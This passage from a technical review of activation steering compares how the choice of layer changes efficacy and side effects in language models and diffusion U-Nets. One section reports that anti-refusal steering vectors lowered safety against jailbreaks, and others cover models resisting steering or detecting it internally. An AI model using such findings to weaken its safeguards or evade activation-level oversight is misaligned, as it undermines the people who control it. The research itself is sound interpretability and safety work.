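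The vectors were also huge. They were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the median difference between the states on a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled examples. To judge their effect, the researchers used a reference intervention that replaced the last token's state with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen block and every later block. Effects are shares of the resulting gain in the target answer's log-probability over an alternative:

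| Intervention at one early block | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector, full length | 54.4% | 82.4% |

In Qwen, multiplying the shortened vector's effect by 77 gives about 54%, almost exactly what the full vector achieved. The response was therefore close to proportional, as the linear approximation predicts, and the natural-sized push failed simply because its effect was small. In Llama, multiplying the small effect by 26 gives only about 44%, less than the full vector achieved, so the response grew faster than the push. These estimates are rough because the small effects are hard to measure precisely.

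### An early push can fade

Real models can also behave somewhat like the toy block that erases a push. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate short stories for emotions such as happiness and sadness after each sentence. They trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the residual stream, then steered the model with the probes' weight vectors.

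Steering at one layer did not change the ratings. To find out why, the researchers tracked the effect with probes at several depths. A push toward happiness at layer 8 raised the probe's reading there, but the increase disappeared within a few layers. When they steered at layers 7 to 14 together, the increase lasted to the output.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a disturbance. In their experiment, the push at one layer failed and the push over a range of layers worked, but this does not establish self-repair. The probe at layer 12 responds to a different direction from the probe at layer 8, so its reading could return to normal even if the original push were still in the residual stream. Steering eight layers also adds eight pushes, and the larger total may explain some of the difference. Measuring how much of the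 added vector remains at each later layer would help separate these explanations. If all of it remained, later blocks would have left it unused instead of cancelling it.

The kind of vector also mattered. In the same study, steering at a single layer was effective with a difference of means, so the layer alone cannot explain the fading. The probe's weights may point in a direction that predicts the ratings well but has little effect on later blocks.

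*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found a second case in diffusion language models, which generate text through repeated denoising. Probes could estimate from the activations how far the denoising had progressed. Steering the activations at layer 6 toward a different point in the process changed these estimates, but they drifted back in later layers and almost matched the unsteered estimates by the final blocks. Steering toward extreme values left a lasting difference. This suggests that whatever counteracts the steering has limited capacity, although the experiment did not identify the components responsible.

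*Steering Awareness* (2025), which tests whether models can detect steering of their own activations, gives weaker evidence of self-repair. Removing the five most important attention heads at any one layer after the push changed the detection rate by less than 3%. Other heads may have taken over, or many heads may have carried the signal from the start. The push did not fade in this case. The changes in the stream for 18 different concepts turned steadily toward a common direction between layers 28 and 41.

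### Vectors trained for one layer at a time

The study of trained vectors from the previous section, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, also provides an unusually complete comparison of depths. For each layer of two models, the researchers trained a separate vector with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. These are mean accuracies on six benchmarks, in percent, with layers numbered from 0:

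| Intervention | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| First layer | 35.1 | 21.0 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Layer 23 | 20.9 | 21.1 |
| Last layer | 29.4 (layer 27) | 14.7 (layer 31) |
| All layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

In Qwen, accuracy rose gradually from 35.1% at the first layer to about 40% at layers 14 to 16. It then mostly stayed between 35% and 39%, apart from a collapse at layers 23 and 24 and a drop at the last layer. Llama's scores were flatter across layers. They peaked at layers 9 to 12 and were mostly between 21% and 23% in the second half, before falling at the very end.

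The models produced these answers by sampling, which greatly lowers the unsteered models' scores. With greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, they score 24.8% and 21.5% without steering. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from steering making the output less random. Under greedy decoding, steering raised Qwen's score to 43.9% at its best layer and 38.7% at its last, while Llama's last-layer vector gave essentially no improvement.

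At the last layer, J is the identity matrix, so the vector adds nearly the same amounts to the token scores whatever the prompt. In Qwen, the vector pointed most strongly toward the token "To", and its largest effect was on the first token of the answer. When the researchers appended "To" to the unsteered model's prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. This is good causal evidence that last-layer steering worked largely by changing how the answer began. In Llama, the equivalent token was "Step", but the vector aligned with it only weakly. Under greedy decoding, appending "Step" even worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbed later tokens.

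A vector added one layer earlier still passes through one block, which can respond to it. One experiment moved the vector for Qwen's second-to-last layer to different points in the final block, much as in the toy example. Added after the whole block, the vector worked only about as well as the last-layer vector. Added between attention and the MLP, it kept more than half of its gain, so the MLP converted part of the push into something useful. Adding the vector only to the values of one attention head recovered the rest, without any change in where the head attended. An attention head's weights sum to 1, so adding the same vector to every value adds a constant to the head's output. Besides "To", the push favored words such as "calculations" and the symbols that begin comments in Python code.

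In Llama, skipping attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head explained the rest.

The collapse at Qwen's layers 23 and 24 had a more local cause. The researchers trained vectors at successive points between layers 24 and 25, and accuracy recovered once they placed the vector after the normalization at the start of layer 25. That normalization limited the effect of a vector added just before it. A layer can be a bad place to steer because of one operation in the next block, even when the layers on either side work well.

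Early layers worked nearly as well as middle ones, so an early push may turn into the vector that would have worked later. This would happen in the toy example, where the early push of (1, 0) becomes (1, 3), which is close in direction to the ideal late push, (0, 1).

The researchers tested this by comparing directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen, when the change caused by steering at layer 14 reached layer 20, its similarity to the vector trained for layer 20 was only 0.11. Other pairs of distant layers had similarly low values.

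At the end of the network, however, steering at any layer except the last caused changes in similar directions, with similarities of at least 0.75. For the last layer's vector, the similarity was about 0.21. So different early and middle pushes reached a similar final change without passing through one another's directions. In terms of the formula, many different vectors v can give a similar J·v. The similarities do not show which blocks produced the final change, and the mechanism in the middle layers is still unknown.

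### Correction through the text

A model can also undo the effect of steering after it starts writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them toward something unrelated. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, although the steering continued.

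The researchers adjusted the strength of each steering direction until the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100, and another language model graded the answers. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and restarting improved 3.8% of its answers. In four smaller models, restarting improved less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

McKenzie and colleagues report that steering Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80 gave higher-quality results and more interpretable self-correction than steering at layer 50. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more blocks to process the change and possibly correct it. But they chose layer 33 after seeing the results, and they give no figures for the comparison. The steering directions also came from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50, not layer 33. For Gemma-2-27B, the team likewise tried two layers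 and kept the earlier one because it produced more self-correction.

Other experiments in the paper make the explanation less likely, at least for the restart itself. The researchers gave the beginning of an off-topic answer to an unsteered copy of the model and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always improved. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases and improved in about half of those. Off-topic text can therefore cause a restart without any push for later blocks to detect. Each new token goes through the network from the first layer, so this kind of correction does not depend on how many blocks come after the push.

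Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The researchers let the steered model continue from three different starting points and scored how relevant the continuations were:

| Text before the continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text of the same length accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the network.

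McKenzie and colleagues found some causal evidence that internal processes contribute to self-correction. They identified 26 autoencoder features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching these features off reduced the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off comparable random features did not reduce it. However, the experiment did not vary the steering layer. Testing whether depth matters would require steering at several layers, using a direction taken from each layer and strengths chosen to derail the first attempt equally often. The same test could help explain why the models differ, because the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B at a relative depth of 0.41 and the four smaller models at 0.48 to 0.62.

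## How does the choice of layer change the collateral damage?

The blocks after a steering vector respond to it on every prompt, including prompts where nothing should change. Moving the vector to another layer could therefore increase the damage, reduce it or replace one kind of damage with another. Most studies of side effects report the damage at only one layer per model, so they cannot show which of these happens.

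In their work on excessive refusal, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviors closely related to the target behavior. Robust specificity means those related behaviors also persist when the input changes.

For general specificity, they measured accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and GSM8K (math problems), and the perplexity of ordinary answers, which is lower when the model finds the text more predictable. For control specificity, they sent the models harmful requests and had a classifier score how harmful the answers were. For robustness, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks. They also built the steering vectors to preserve refusal of harmful requests. These are the results for a difference of means, as changes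 in percentage points:

| Model | Complies with harmless requests | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +8 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +32 | +1 | +1 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +18 | 0 | 0 | +4 | −16 |

General abilities changed little, and the models still refused most plain harmful requests. With a jailbreak, however, safety fell in every model, as it did under the other four steering methods in the study. General damage can also be larger than this. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), average coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

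Goyal and Daumé traced the loss of robustness to the activations. At layer 20, the activations for harmful requests with a jailbreak were close to those for harmless requests, so a vector that increased compliance with one group also increased it with the other. Steering might do less of this damage at another layer if the two groups are easier to tell apart there. The researchers searched every layer and chose the one that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful requests without a jailbreak. They didn't use jailbreaks to choose the layer, and they don't report results by layer.

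### KL divergence and the efficiency ratio

Running several benchmarks at every layer is expensive. A cheaper measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, on prompts unrelated to the target:

KL = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of token x without steering, Q(x) is its probability with steering, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If steering changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.03. If it instead swaps the first two probabilities, the divergence is 0.63. The divergence is zero only if no probability changes. It picks up shifts too small to change the most likely token, but it doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

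Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, divided the intended effect by this measure of damage:

efficiency = ΔP / KL

ΔP is the rise in the probability of a target token, and KL is the divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. One comparison used Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers are numbered from 0, and five families of short completions. In the arithmetic family, for example, the prompts are sums such as "2 + 5 =" and the vector pushes toward the answer "9". Billa compared the middle layer with a late layer chosen by a logit-lens score. The last column here is ΔP divided by the efficiency:

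| Family and layer | ΔP | Efficiency | Implied KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, layer 24 | 0.157 | 1.310 | 0.12 |
| Word transformation, layer 24 | 0.386 | 0.831 | 0.46 |
| Analogy, layer 24 | 0.191 | 0.415 | 0.46 |
| Arithmetic, layer 23 | 0.239 | 0.837 | 0.29 |
| Geography, layer 25 | 0.003 | 0.279 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, layer 13 | 0.006 | 0.094 | 0.06 |
| Other four families, layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.000 | unknown |

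The late layers were more efficient in all five families, meaning they had more effect per unit of collateral damage, measured by KL divergence. Both KL values can be recovered only for arithmetic. There, the late layer did between four and five times as much damage as the middle one, but was still more efficient because its effect was about 40 times as large.

A vector that hardly works can also have a good ratio if it does very little damage. When Billa compared concepts on the same model, a vector for Europe and Asia had a ΔP of 0.198 and a KL of 0.059, for an efficiency of 3.3. A vector for odd and even numbers had a similar efficiency, 3.4, with a ΔP of only 0.006 and a KL of 0.002.

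The ratio of ΔP to KL also depends on the strength of the push, α. KL is at its minimum of zero when α = 0, so for small pushes it grows in proportion to α², while ΔP grows in proportion to α. Halving a small push therefore roughly doubles its efficiency. Across 27 concepts, the rank correlation between vector length and KL divergence was 0.96. Billa added the raw difference of means at each layer, so some of the extra damage at layer 23 may come from a longer vector.

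These figures are approximate. For arithmetic at layer 23, the paper lists a ΔP of 0.239 in this comparison but 0.130 in another table. For sequence at layer 24, it lists 0.157 and 0.350, respectively.

### Behaviors that shift together

KL divergence gives no indication of which behaviors have changed. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, steered three models to reduce hallucination or bias, among other targets, and tested them on 17 datasets. They summarized the side effects as

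entanglement = √( (1/n) · Σ (y_d′ − y_d)² )

where y_d and y_d′ are the scores on dataset d before and after steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the target area. If four scores change by +3, −4, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is 2.5. Squaring stops changes in opposite directions from cancelling, but it also makes an improvement count as much as a deterioration.

Social behaviors, such as sycophancy or describing oneself as human, and moral and political judgments shifted most, whatever the target. Entanglement in these areas peaked at over 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in the other models, while entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2%. The direction of a shift could depend on the model. Steering against answers that contradict the given context made Gemma-2-2B lean further left politically and Llama-3.1-8B further right.

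We can't tell from this study whether depth affected the damage, because Siu and colleagues searched every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth for each method and reported only the setting that worked best. Some methods also changed activations only at the selected layer, while others changed them at many layers.

As a safeguard, the search discarded any setting with a KL divergence above 0.1 on unrelated prompts. Without it, entanglement often more than doubled. So the same methods can do far more damage at some combinations of layer and strength than at others, but the test doesn't separate the effect of layer from the effect of strength.

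In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviors, one at a time, and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviors. Steering toward one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general.

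About 64% of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. Side effects could also reverse depending on which behavior was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues steered each model at only one layer, at a relative depth of about 0.46, so they did not measure how side effects vary with depth either. However, their forecasts suggest that later blocks help determine the side effects. Forecasts made by comparing a steering vector directly with linear probes for other behaviors had rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.34 with the measured side effects. The correlations rose to between 0.35 and 0.39 when the researchers first passed the vector through a linear map that imitates the next four or five layers. This map plays the same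 role as J in the linear approximation. If later blocks shape the side effects, steering at a different layer should change them. Testing this directly would mean repeating the measurements at several layers, and a single layer took about 128,000 generations per model.

### Do early layers break the text and late layers do little?

Some evidence supports the common claim that steering breaks fluency at early layers and does little at late ones. *Line of Sight* (2025) steered a model that takes both images and text, and found that steering of equal strength had less effect at deeper layers. The researchers also set the activations at all image positions to zero, one layer at a time. This ruined the model's descriptions at early layers but had almost no effect on coherence after layer 12. By then, the model had apparently moved the information it needed out of the image positions. Late steering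 may have done little because the remaining layers hardly used the positions it changed. That explanation would not apply to steering at the text position that produces the next token.

Billa measured how much small random pushes changed the token scores, per unit of push. For arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, this sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, which is consistent with the claim, but it rose to 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer. Part of the fall may come from longer activations at later layers.

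Steering at a late layer can do serious damage. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions about whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The unsteered model almost always answered "entailment". For example, it answered that "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice".

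Steering at layer 13 corrected all of these mistakes when the researchers applied the vector only to the kinds of question that the model got wrong. The same vector cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on questions that the model already answered well. In every error, the model wrongly answered "contradiction".

At layer 2, steering raised accuracy by only 15.4 points and caused 3,465 side effects. Yuan and Vlachos contrast this with zero side effects at layer 13, but they got zero because they didn't apply the vector to the other questions. Without this restriction, overall accuracy at layer 13 was 68.3%. Adding a fixed bonus to the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy and caused 5,196 side effects. So steering at layer 13 was more effective here, but probably not less damaging.

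A test on unrelated prompts could miss this kind of damage. The bonus that matched the steering vector was 3 points on the model's token scores. If "contradiction" has a probability of 30% on some question, this bonus raises it to about 90%, with a KL divergence of 1.0. If its probability is 0.001% on another prompt, the same bonus raises it to only 0.02%, with a divergence of about 0.0002. The output would be fluent in both cases. Detecting the problem requires testing control specificity on questions where the favored word is a plausible but wrong answer.

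### Comparing layers at equal efficacy

The claim about early and late layers usually rests on pushes of equal strength, which can mislead about damage just as it can about efficacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering at two layers gives these gains in the target behavior and losses on an unrelated benchmark, in percentage points:

| Push as a share of activation length | Layer 8: gain | Layer 8: loss | Layer 24: gain | Layer 24: loss |
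|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 20% | 60 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 40% | 65 | 50 | 40 | 18 |

A researcher who needs a gain of 40 points would lose 6 points by intervening at layer 8 and 18 at layer 24, even though a push of 20% causes a larger loss at layer 8 (20 points) than at layer 24 (5 points).

On a graph with gain on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, each layer has a curve that starts at zero and moves right and upward as the push grows. For a given gain, the better layer is the one with the lower curve. If two curves cross, the better layer depends on how large an effect the researcher wants. A curve can also become almost vertical, as layer 8's does near a gain of 65, where a stronger push adds damage but hardly any further effect.

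The arithmetic results in Gemma-2-2B allow a rough comparison of damage at equal effect. The push at layer 23 had about 40 times the effect of the one at layer 13, but it also did more damage, with a KL of 0.29 compared with 0.06. A push one-fortieth as strong at layer 23 should have had roughly the same effect as the one at layer 13. Since KL falls with the square of a small push, the damage at layer 23 would have dropped by a factor of about 1,600, to 0.0002. The approximation is crude over such a wide range, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the late layer does much less damage for the same effect on this task. The task was to produce one particular token, which should favor late layers, so the result may not carry over to traits such as sycophancy.

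The label experiment is harder to judge by this standard. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength corrected the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but their table lists perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse at 1.5. If the table is right, a lower strength would have avoided the damage at layer 13.

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) comes closer to measuring a curve for every layer. The project steered a model's prose between calm and stormy passages at 28 layers and eight strengths, from 5% to 50% of the activation's length. The middle layers, which researchers usually prefer, gave the best control at moderate to high strengths, but coherence fell as strength rose, so the most effective settings were not the safest.

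An approach that takes less computation is to set a limit on damage and look for the largest effect within it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tried two layers and five strengths and, among the settings with a coherence score of at least 75, kept the one that produced the strongest expression of the trait. The search used only five questions per setting, which are enough to rule out gibberish but too few to reliably distinguish between two similar layers.

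Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, drew trade-off curves for many steering methods, with the average of eleven side effects plotted against how clearly the answers expressed a target concept. Side effects generally grew with efficacy, and no steering method achieved more than a good prompt without also doing more damage. All the single-layer methods used layer 20, so the curves do not compare depths. But Yang and colleagues did test Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which sets a separate strength for each token, both at one layer and at all layers. These are the changes for Gemma-2-2B, on scales from 0 to 2:

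| Measure | Layer 20 only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept expression | 0.78 | 1.31 |
| Loss of relevance to the instruction | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Steering at all layers had a larger effect and did less damage on both measures, so it was better even without adjusting for efficacy.

Adding vectors at many layers can still damage the text, however. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), a multi-layer version of contrastive activation addition made the text incoherent at moderate strengths, with normalized perplexity above the limit of 1.5. That method computes each vector separately as a difference of means, so the vectors' effects can add up in ways that nobody has checked. Training the interventions together lets each one adjust to the others, which may be why the all-layer version did so much better in Yang and colleagues' test.

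## Which blocks of a diffusion U-Net control which parts of an image?

Moving an intervention from one block of a U-Net to another can change its depth, the resolution it acts on, whether the block receives the prompt, and how much information bypasses the edit through skip connections. In a language transformer, the same move mainly changes the depth, because the blocks all have the same design.

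### The route through the network

A picture of 512 × 512 pixels enters Stable Diffusion's U-Net as a compressed grid of 64 × 64 positions. At the bottleneck the grid is 8 × 8, so each position corresponds to a region of 64 × 64 pixels. Encoder blocks come before the bottleneck, and decoder blocks come after it.

In *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) count four encoder blocks and four decoder blocks in versions 1 and 2 of the model. Three skip connections link each encoder block to the opposite decoder block, for a total of twelve. Each decoder block combines the activations from these connections with those coming up from the bottleneck, so it can use detail that the bottleneck's 8 × 8 grid is too coarse to hold.

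SDXL Turbo is a faster version of SDXL with the same layout of 11 cross-attention blocks, which are named by location. For example, down.2.1 is at the end of the downward path, mid.0 is at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 are at the start of the upward path. These four blocks all work at the same resolution, which is 16 × 16 for a 512 × 512 image. SDXL shrinks its grid less than Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 do.

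### Editing faces at the bottleneck

Early research on steering U-Nets focused on the bottleneck. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) added a vector Δh to the bottleneck activations of a frozen model and called the space of these activations h-space. They used CLIP to train Δh so that the image would better match a description such as "smiling face". The same vector had the same effect on different images, a longer vector had a stronger effect, and adding the vectors for two attributes changed both attributes.

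Their method treats the two parts of a denoising step differently. With the usual deterministic sampler, each step computes

x_(t−1) = √ᾱ_(t−1) · P_t + D_t

where P_t is the network's current estimate of the finished picture and D_t supplies the noise that should remain after the step. Kwon and colleagues computed P_t with the edited activations and D_t with the original ones, which takes two runs of the network per step. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found that editing both terms also works, but has a weaker effect.

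Haas and colleagues also swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every denoising step, while keeping the noise the same. This swapped high-level traits such as gender but not the backgrounds. The bottleneck therefore controlled much of the content but not the whole picture, because the decoder still received the original skip connections.

Pushing the bottleneck activations along the directions where they varied most across samples changed the pose, smile, gender or age of the face. Random pushes of the same size hardly changed the picture, and larger ones ruined it. For more local edits, Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian, as in the linear approximation for language models, to find the directions with the largest effect on the network's output for a particular face. Pushes in these directions opened or closed the eyes, for instance, or raised the eyebrows.

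Kwon and colleagues tested their method on models that generate faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms, among others. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kwon and colleagues also compared layers and found that the bottleneck gave the most effective and interpretable edits.

He and colleagues measured how clean such edits are. Their own method also intervenes at the bottleneck, but uses a single sparse autoencoder feature that they matched to the desired attribute. These are the averages for making 32 faces smile:

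| Method | CLIP match to the target | LPIPS distance from the original | Facial identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction without an edit | 0.126 | 0.169 | 0.943 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 0.192 | 0.358 | 0.238 |
| He and colleagues | 0.192 | 0.243 | 0.566 |

Identity similarity, measured with a face-recognition network, is higher when the two pictures look like the same person. Both methods matched the description equally well, but the older one changed the person far more. So even at a site that allows clean edits, some edits can change more than intended. He and colleagues' method also preserved identity better for the other four attributes they tested, although its CLIP match was slightly lower for big noses and blond hair.

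### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

In a text-to-image model, the prompt acts on many blocks, which may use different parts of it. Voynov and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving layers different versions of the prompt. According to Surkov and colleagues, some sets of layers had more influence on objects and others on style. This made it possible to influence an object's shape and its appearance through different layers.

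Surkov and colleagues looked for individual features inside the blocks. They first removed the update of each of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks in turn, inspected the resulting pictures for five prompts, and kept the four blocks that seemed to matter most. For each of the four, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features on the block's updates for 1.5 million prompts. Each picture had 256 positions, which gave 384 million training vectors per block.

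To measure what the features do, they built a benchmark called RIEBench. One example turns a bunny into a pig:

1. SDXL Turbo generates two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ only in the words "bunny" and "pig".
2. A segmentation model marks the animal in each picture.
3. A score ranks the features of all four blocks by how much more active they are in the pig than in the bunny.
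4. SDXL Turbo generates the bunny again, while the researchers add the highest-ranked features and subtract the lowest-ranked ones at the marked positions.

The score of a feature is

γ = s_pig / Σ s_pig − s_bunny / Σ s_bunny

where s is the feature's average activation in the marked region and the sums run over features. A feature that makes up 4% of the activation in the pig and 1% in the bunny scores 0.03.

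The benchmark has 296 examples in nine categories. Surkov and colleagues varied the number and strength of the features and measured how CLIP similarity to the edit's prompt rose with LPIPS distance from the original picture. At a given distance, autoencoder features had higher similarity than individual neurons in every category except deleting objects. They also did better than a simple steering method that transferred the blocks' whole updates, although that method was highly effective too. In one failed deletion, the object moved to another part of the picture.

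The researchers then counted how often the ranking selected features from each block:

| Block | What removing the block changed | Edits that selected its features most |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Overall composition, including the size, orientation and framing of objects | None; rarely selected |
| mid.0 | Something subtle and hard to describe | None; little effect |
| up.0.0 | Local details | Adding, deleting or changing an object; changing content or pose |
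| up.0.1 | Most colors and textures | Changing color, material, background or style |

The results for the two upward blocks fit what the researchers saw when they removed those blocks. The result for down.2.1 does not fit, because this block had a strong effect in the hand-made examples.

The count measures a block's effect only indirectly, because it depends on how much a feature's activation differs between the two runs, not on how much adding the feature changes the picture. The benchmark is also biased against down.2.1. Both runs start from the same noise and use nearly the same prompt, so their compositions are probably similar. A feature that is equally active in both runs scores zero, even if it controls the entire composition. None of the nine categories requires a new layout. A more direct test would transfer features from one block at a time and compare the resulting curves of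 CLIP similarity and LPIPS distance.

Another experiment by Surkov and colleagues comes closer to this. They took pictures in which a feature was highly active, added or subtracted ten times its usual contribution, and measured how far the pixel colors moved. The maximum possible distance is 765. These are the averages for each block:

| Block | Subtracting: where the feature was active | Subtracting: elsewhere | Adding: where the feature was active | Adding: elsewhere |
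|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148 | 116 | 129 | 106 |
| mid.0 | 69 | 32 | 60 | 30 |
| up.0.0 | 105 | 38 | 89 | 37 |
| up.0.1 | 125 | 27 | 99 | 35 |

(The paper's caption gives the two regions in the opposite order, but its text and its example pictures support the order used here.)

By this measure, down.2.1 has the largest effect of the four blocks and mid.0 the smallest. This matches the count for mid.0 but contradicts it for down.2.1. Subtracting a feature of up.0.1 changed the image nearly five times as much where the feature was active as elsewhere, compared with 1.3 times for down.2.1. So up.0.1 suits a local change of texture, whereas an edit at down.2.1 is likely to alter the rest of the picture. Pixel distance is an imperfect measure too, because moving an object slightly to the left can change many pixels without changing what the picture shows.

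Features of down.2.1 can also create content without a prompt. Surkov and colleagues left the prompt empty and turned on a single feature, with the block's others switched off. The resulting pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to a written description of the feature, compared with 0.21 for pictures in which the feature was naturally most active and 0.12 for random pictures. The same procedure at up.0.1 produced mostly textures.

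### Conflicting results at the bottleneck

The weak effect of mid.0 is surprising, because Kwon and colleagues got their best edits at the bottleneck. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) compared blocks directly in a much smaller model and also found that the bottleneck was not the best place to intervene. The model had been trained without class labels to generate 32 × 32-pixel pictures like those in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the researchers steered it toward each of the dataset's ten classes, such as trucks or frogs.

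Their steering direction comes from a classifier that learns which directions in the activations separate the target class from the rest. This choice can matter a great deal. For one dog breed in a larger model, the learned direction produced the right breed in 30.5% of pictures, while a difference of means reached only 6.2%. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared three blocks, with 256 pictures per class:

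| Block | Grid | Pictures of the requested class |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder block | 8 × 8 | 97.9% |
| Bottleneck | 4 × 4 | 47.4% |
| Decoder block | 8 × 8 | 95.4% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the bottleneck result is well above chance. However, the method also corrects the noisy image toward the target class in the early steps, and in the main experiment this correction alone reached 62%. If the comparison of blocks used the same correction, steering at the bottleneck made the result worse.

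Adding too large a vector could do that, and in the main experiment the vector was as long as the activation itself. Wang and colleagues report one result per block and no search for the best strength at each, so part of the gap may come from using a strength that suited the 8 × 8 blocks better.

They suggest two other causes, the skip connections and the low resolution. Skip connections could dilute an edit by mixing in activations that it didn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decoder block computes 0.3·b + 0.7·s, where b comes from the bottleneck and s comes from an encoder block through a skip connection, and that the bottleneck passes on its input unchanged. A push of 10 at the bottleneck then changes the result by only 3. The same push at the encoder block changes both b and s by 10, so the result also changes by 10. A push of 10 applied after the decoder block has combined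 b and s also changes the result by 10. The CIFAR-10 results follow this pattern. Later skip connections bring in more unedited activations on the way up to 32 × 32, but they did not prevent the decoder edit from working.

A 4 × 4 grid has only 16 positions for the whole picture, which leaves little room to specify a shape. Wang and colleagues' experiments with faces support resolution as an explanation. Their face model has an 8 × 8 bottleneck, and steering there without the early correction produced the requested combination in 100% of pictures for both young women and old men. Young women were an easy test, because most faces in the data were young and more were female than male. Old men were a harder one, because the researchers had only about 1,900 old faces to learn from, compared with 20,000 young ones. The pictures of old men also had the worst image quality of the eight combinations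 tested. The face model has skip connections too, so skip connections alone do not make a bottleneck useless.

Schaerf and colleagues tested the skip connections in Stable Diffusion. They generated one picture, stored its activations and inserted some of them while generating a second picture from another prompt. Replacing the bottleneck activations had almost no visible effect, unlike in the face models. Replacing the activations in the three skip connections nearest the bottleneck also had little effect.

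The next three skip connections, from the 16 × 16 part of the encoder, had a large and coherent effect. In one example, the new picture kept the colors and stripes of a zebra but took on the outline of an elephant and the savannah behind it. Two of the three connections produced most of this effect. One of them alone carried over the outline of the foreground, and the two together determined the whole layout. Connections farther from the bottleneck produced distortions or something like a blend of the two pictures' pixels.

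This evidence about the different groups consists of example pictures, but Schaerf and colleagues measured the two most important connections in a test of style transfer. Using both connections gave an LPIPS distance of 0.57 from the original picture and a CLIP score of 26.3 for the new style. Using only the connection that carries the foreground gave 0.67 and 28.6. Adding the second connection therefore preserved more of the original but weakened the new style.

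Wang and colleagues also chose the 16 × 16 part of the encoder when they steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward blurred backgrounds. Background sharpness fell by 28%, and the main subject often remained recognizable. They did not compare this block with others in that model.

The results at the bottleneck come from quite different experiments:

| Study | Model | Bottleneck grid | Intervention | Effect |
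|---|---|---|---|---|
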